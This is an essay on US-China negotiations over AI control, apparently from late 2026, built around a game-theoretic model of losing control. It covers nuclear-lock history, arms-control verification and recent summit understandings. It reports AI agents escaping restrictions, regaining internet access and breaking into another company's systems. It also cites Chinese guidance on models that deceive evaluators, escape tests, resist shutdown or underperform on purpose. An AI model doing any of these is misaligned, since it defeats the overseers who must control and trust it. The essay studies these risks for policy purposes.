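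In early July, after its agents had overloaded an internal service and caused an outage, OpenAI had to choose between resuming its tests and investigating further. Its security team blocked a known flaw, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The company did not know how much risk it was taking. By July 8 the agents had regained access to the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The training pauses that followed probably took more time than a longer investigation would have.

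A government in a war, or in a close race for some decisive ability, may still prefer speed, because damage that comes after victory matters less to it. Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Navy secretary, argued against this reasoning on military grounds in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He wrote that being ahead of other countries is not the same as being secure. New military systems are complex and opaque, and they interact with other systems in ways that nobody can fully test. He therefore expected the American armed forces to lose control of some of what they created, through accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage.

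Better weapons may deter an enemy from attacking, but they do not prevent accidents. Danzig also pointed out that other countries usually acquire a new technology soon after its inventor does, and that their safety standards may be lower. The country that rushed ahead would then have to worry about their accidents as well as its own. He doubted that leaving the final decision to a person would help much, since that person would depend on information from the machines.

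Danzig did not expect militaries to give up the race. He wanted them to design and plan for failure, and to work with their opponents on the danger. In the two-state model, his argument amounts to a warning that governments underestimate q, the chance of losing control. It will not persuade a general who accepts the warning but thinks his own program is an exception.

### When someone else pays

Hugging Face and the Australian agencies bore some of the losses from OpenAI's failures. An owner will spend too little on control if it counts only its own losses, just as a state in the two-state model ignores the damage its system does to a rival.

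Courts can correct some of this for companies. On November 16 California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, seeking damages and an order to stop the conduct. KPBS reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Even if California loses, the prospect of more suits gives companies a reason to spend more on control than their own losses would justify.

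Governments are much harder to sue, and their military systems would mostly harm foreigners. But they have to fear retaliation, because a country that finds a rival's AI agents in its power grid cannot easily tell an accident from an attack. In the two-state model at G = 4, each state violates the agreement even if the other complies. If retaliation would do a violator more than a third of the damage its system does to its rival, each state instead complies as long as the other does. Retaliation for NotPetya, however, did Russia far less than a third of the damage the attack caused, so a government might reasonably expect only light retaliation.

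### Locks on nuclear weapons

Armed forces have objected to this kind of control before. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, explains that commanders feared a lock might fail or the code might not reach them in time. A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, and a measure that helps with one aim can interfere with the other.

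Members of Congress who visited allied bases in Europe in 1960 found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their unauthorized use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the armed forces later fitted them to many others. The locks also eased doubts in Congress about leaving the weapons in Europe.

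This history supports the view that a state can value control even when its armed forces expect it to weaken them. But the president and Congress wanted the locks more than did the officers who would have had to use the weapons. The same disagreement could arise over AI. A head of government may want a system that never exceeds its orders, while the unit running it wants results and would choose a less restricted model if nobody stopped it.

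Officers can also undermine a lock after accepting it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force denied it. American missile submarines, which might lose contact with Washington during a war, had no comparable locks until the 1990s. A lock that only its operators could release would pose the same problem for an AI system that has to work without a link to them.

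A lock on a bomb is also simpler than control over a model. Engineers can test the lock thousands of times without the bomb adapting to it, and the lock does not reduce the bomb's yield.

### Giving a rival the locks

An accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans whether or not American weapons had locks, so the United States had reason to want the Soviet Union to install them too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the American locks in a public speech, where Soviet officials could learn of them. Jeffrey Ding examines this and later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Sharing such information makes it easier for a rival to control its own systems, so the rival gains less by violating an agreement.

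Ding argues that a state's willingness to share depends partly on how complex the technology is. An official can explain the basic idea of a lock in a speech. More complex safety systems require know-how that engineers acquire by working together, which may reveal secrets about the weapons. Sharing these systems is easier when scientists on both sides already have good working relationships. American and Russian weapons laboratories developed such relationships in the 1990s, but the United States declined to share its locks with China.

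Some methods for controlling AI are simple enough to publish in a paper. Others might require engineers to examine a rival's models and training data, and the United States and China have few of the contacts that would make this easier. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says competition between the two countries has derailed their official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organizations met to keep expert discussions going at the joint nuclear security center that the two countries had opened outside Beijing ten years earlier.

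A government also has less reason to share control methods with a rival if controllable systems are more useful. A method that keeps a model on task and makes its reports reliable would prevent accidents, but it would also help the rival's army and economy, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. A government would hesitate to share such a method unless it feared the rival's accidents more than the rival's strength. It could more easily share methods that prevent rare disasters without improving a model's everyday work, such as ways to stop the model from copying itself onto new machines.

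## How governments judge the cost

A government that overestimates what it would gain by breaking an agreement may break it even when compliance would serve it better. Officials' beliefs about the cost therefore matter as much as the true cost. The United States and China have revealed some of their beliefs in their AI talks since 2023. Neither has accepted a ban on AI that replicates autonomously or deceives its overseers, but they have made several smaller commitments.

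### From Geneva to Washington

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the dangers of AI. The talks, held in Switzerland the following year, went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

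Sullivan was describing the other side's motives, and his remark does not specify what kind of trap they had in mind. Inspection would help if Chinese officials fear that Washington would cheat, but not if they think an equal limit would keep China in second place even if both sides complied. Washington turned down Soviet naval proposals in the 1980s for a reason similar to the second concern.

Sullivan also thought that Beijing was less interested than Washington in building AI that matches people at every intellectual task, and so found talk of losing control abstract. A state with no plans to build such a system would lose little by promising not to. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is behind by choice. He points out that the heads of its top AI laboratories complain that they have too little computing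 power. If he is right, China may want the same systems as the United States, and its officials could believe they would lose a lot by forgoing them.

China's public statements from those years are a poor guide to how its diplomats negotiated. In July 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, collected this and many similar remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate. Yet within about a year of the speech, Chinese delegates in Switzerland were dismissing the same danger.

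Biden and Xi did reach one understanding, agreeing in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments with its skill at breaking into computer systems. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. He said they saw a winner-take-all race.

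When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes both commitments and refers to the technology as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, includes the same commitments but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

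Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that around the time of the summit he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi sounded more cautious at the White House, where he said the development of AI must always be under human control, but he did not propose a rule requiring either country to change what it was building.

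### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". When the interviewer asked how this fitted with winning the AI race, Bessent replied that the race was a separate matter in which the United States must stay ahead (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He said that requiring a human in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

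Bessent is probably right that the cost is low for the largest operations. An invasion takes months to prepare, so a general can spend an hour reviewing the final order with almost no delay. The cost is higher when machines have to respond quickly. A low-flying missile that appears 25 kilometers from a ship at 300 meters a second will arrive in about 80 seconds, and navies already have guns that can fire at such missiles automatically. Bessent's account refers to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase could forbid automatic fire, but the second probably would not.

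He did not define "major" or "involved". Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had warned about this kind of gap in September. He urged the United States and China to agree on what human control means, so that they could not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. His proposals, which came from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, also included red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and against AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

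According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentions the Shenzhen understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". All the evidence that China accepted a military limit therefore comes from the American side. Xi may well have agreed to it, but a Chinese general could break it without contradicting anything his government has published.

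Bessent also commands no troops. Seven weeks earlier Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who approves whatever the machine recommends is still "involved", so armed forces could comply with the Shenzhen understanding and lose very little speed.

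In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. Officials who share his view will think a state gives up much more by accepting any limit that slows a weapon.

Shortly before he met Xi that week, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust regulation", which would be a broader objection. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He seems willing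 to accept safety rules if they don't cost too much. A ban on autonomous replication might be acceptable to him, since people could still order all the copies they wanted, but a requirement to delay the best American models almost certainly would not be.

Meanwhile, Washington was intensifying competition. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in foreign data centers. Bessent defended the restrictions in the same interview where he described the understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American officials evidently see no conflict between the two policies, but Chinese officials, who already suspected a trap, might see one.

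### China's framework

TC260, the Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards, has come closer to the two prohibitions than the leaders have in any agreement. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was the first of three editions. The second added detailed technical advice for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0, from September 2026, names models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. It also mentions industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly on tests.

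This is a considerable change from the Chinese delegation's attitude in Switzerland. In the two-state model, it suggests that Chinese officials now give q, the chance of losing control, a higher value than they did in 2024, and so expect to gain less by cheating. Xi's call for measures to "forestall loss of control", in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, also supports this interpretation.

But the framework is guidance that Chinese developers do not have to follow, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained to The Indian Express. It recommends safety checks during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe. China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public. Regulators can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms, but those rules would mostly not cover a model that a laboratory or an army kept for its own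 use.

Beijing has been less receptive to proposals that would require it to give up more. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development. In the same essay he proposed blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead. Asked about it, China's foreign ministry said that spreading "threat narratives" would only disrupt global governance. Zhao noted that the ministry was responding to Amodei's framing, not taking a position on slowing down.

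### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought publicly over limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic had supplied the model under a contract worth up to $200 million, whose terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

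Both of Anthropic's conditions limited how its AI could be used, whereas the prohibitions on replication and deception mainly limit what a model does without being asked. A general who resents a supplier's veto over his targets has no similar reason to want a model that lies to him. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that armed forces would object to honest, controllable AI.

In practice, limits on use and limits on a model's behavior are not always easy to tell apart. A supplier can enforce a limit on use by training the model to refuse, and an officer who is refused may not care which kind of limit caused it. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was also partly about behavior, because Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for them. If engineers made models more reliable, that reason for the limit would weaken.

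The dispute shows that a government can find a promise costly even when it has no plans to do what the promise forbids. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement, but the department would not let a contract rule them out. It may have wanted to keep its options open for a future war, or it may have objected to a private company making the decision. Either way, it would probably object more strongly to giving a foreign government a say.

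Nine months later the same administration said publicly that it had reached an understanding with China about human involvement in military action. Anthropic could have withdrawn its model if the Pentagon broke the contract, whereas Xi would have had no written text to appeal to and no way to check compliance. The subject was similar in both cases, but the government resisted the version that the other party could enforce.

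### Why inspection can cost more than the ban

A written and enforceable agreement would need some way to check compliance, and checking can expose secrets a state needs to protect. Building weapons is costly, so two rivals should often be able to agree to build fewer and keep the same balance between them, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. It has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

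The two-state model can show how this happens. At G = 4, as before, a cheat gains 1, or loses 4 if its rival finds out and violates for one round in return, so inspectors have to catch more than a quarter of violations to deter it. Now suppose that hosting inspectors costs each state V in lost secrecy every round, and that they leave when the agreement breaks down. Being caught then costs the cheat only 4 − V, because it also gets rid of the inspectors for a round. They must therefore catch a share d of violations such that

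d > 1/(4 − V)

The table applies this to some invented kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Secrecy lost, V | Violations caught | Needed to deter cheating | Agreement holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5 | 20% | 29% | No |
| Moderate | 2 | 45% | 50% | No |
| Thorough | 3.5 | 95% | More than 100% | No |
| Light, with better technology | 0.5 | 60% | 29% | Yes |

In the first three rows, no agreement is workable, even though both states would be better off if both complied. Thorough inspection catches nearly every violation but still fails, because it leaves the agreement worth so little to the states that losing it is hardly a punishment. A longer punishment would help a little, but cheaper or more accurate inspection would help much more.

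Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries: the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had to let UN inspectors search for forbidden weapons, but it obstructed them, partly because it feared they would show the United States where to strike. American newspapers later reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq's fear therefore had some basis, though it also had other reasons to obstruct the inspectors, including that it wanted its neighbors to think it might still have the weapons.

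### What inspectors would need to see

Checking the two AI prohibitions would expose different secrets, depending on what the inspectors wanted to know.

| Question | What inspectors would need | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Are unapproved copies running in declared data centers? | An inventory of chips, records of what they run, approval logs | How much computing power the state has and what it is for |
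| Could a model get out? | The design of the network, and permission to attack it | How to get in |
| Could a model replicate if it got out? | Tests with its restrictions removed | How good it is at cyberattacks |
| Does it mislead its overseers? | The model, its written reasoning, some of its training data | What it can do, and what makes it misbehave |
| Is the tested model the one in service? | A digital fingerprint of its weights, and access to the machines that run it | Where the state relies on AI |

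To check for replication, inspectors could compare the copies running in a data center with the ones people had approved, but this would miss a model that had escaped to machines elsewhere, which the state might not know about. Inspectors would do better to check whether a model could escape, but they would need the network plans that would be most useful to a thief. A state might accept such an inspection by a neutral body it trusted, or by a rival if the state could change its defenses afterward.

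Since 2025, work on verification has concentrated on confirming that a state is following the rules without showing its rival the models or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large AI projects. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, using several methods in case one fails, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attacker.

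These verification proposals cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips. That scale is sensible for checking how states train their most powerful models, and monitoring at that scale would help inspectors confirm that a data center was running only what its owner had declared. It would not catch a small model that had spread to household devices. A ban on replication may therefore need both monitoring of large data centers and reports from the owners of infected machines, who would usually find the copies first.

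Checking for honesty is harder still. A chip can record which program ran, but whether that program misleads its overseers depends on how it behaves in thousands of situations. Both states could agree on a test, run it on the model inside a sealed computer and let the inspectors see only the score. This would protect the weights but limit the inspectors to general questions, and some of the misaligned models described earlier could pass such a test. An enemy could also use the prompts that do set off misbehavior to turn the model against its owner.

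American officials would have a particular reason to worry about letting Chinese inspectors question their models. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by training cheaper ones on their answers. An honesty inspection also consists of asking a model many questions, but it would need far fewer. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies had obtained some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Putting all 1,500 prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark to a model ten times each would produce 15,000 answers, or about a thousandth as many. Those answers would reveal little, far less than access to weights or training data would.

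China, by contrast, would have reason to hide how advanced its AI program is. Some American officials remember earlier negotiations, over trade and cybersecurity, in which Beijing presented itself as the weaker party and won better terms. Others suspect it of concealing an advanced program. Inspection might show that China was further behind than its rivals feared, which would reassure them but also show them how hard they could press. If it showed that China was further ahead, Washington would probably speed up its own program. A state could therefore regret letting inspectors in even if it had complied fully.

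### Commitments governments treat as cheap

The table sets out what the two governments have committed themselves to so far.

| Commitment | Evidence for it | What a state would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons, 2024 | Leaders' agreement, in an official American statement | Nothing it was known to be doing |
| A regular dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Statements by both governments | Nothing |
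| A channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Statements by both governments | It would have to disclose some incidents |
| Humans take part in major military actions, November 2026 | Bessent's account | Unclear |
| Warnings about deception and escape, September 2026 | Chinese technical guidance | Nothing by law |

The nuclear commitment covers a decision that no leader would want to hand to a machine, so it could reassure others without changing anyone's plans. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called it an important point of agreement, but she also saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into their nuclear systems and the systems around them. They can do this and still keep a human at the last step, though that person may depend on information from the AI.

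Erica Lonergan (2026) assessed the September agreement before the Shenzhen summit in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* She argues that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI or alter the balance between them. She compares them to confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that rivals take to avoid misunderstanding each other. She does not count them as arms control because they have no means of enforcement or verification. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was a more demanding confidence-building measure because it prohibited specific actions by captains.

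The incident channel could come to require something similar. The two governments announced it without saying which incidents would qualify or what each would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. That is close to the behavior the replication ban is meant to prevent. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

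A low threshold would make a government reveal more to its rival. Reporting every escape would show which of its models were hard to control and, in time, how good they were at breaking into computer systems. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information. A high threshold would protect more information but leave out escapes that do no visible damage, which a rival is least likely to discover by itself.

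Either country might also fail to use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials did not answer American calls on an existing military hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A government also cannot report an incident it has not heard about, and OpenAI took eight days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

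Bessent has suggested that the dialogue may go further. According to The Straits Times, he said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He has also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Exchanging test methods would reveal much less than letting a rival run the tests. It could still help each government find deception in its own models, and a better estimate of the danger might make both less willing to take the risk.

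Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The evidence so far supports him. The two governments have readily agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people in charge of decisions they already meant to leave to people, but they have not accepted any limit on what they build or any inspection by the other side.

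Their reluctance does not prove that they would find the two prohibitions burdensome. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed them to the other, and Trump's objections were to regulation in general. The incident channel would be an earlier test of what they will accept. Triolo notes that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, including failures they might prefer to keep quiet.
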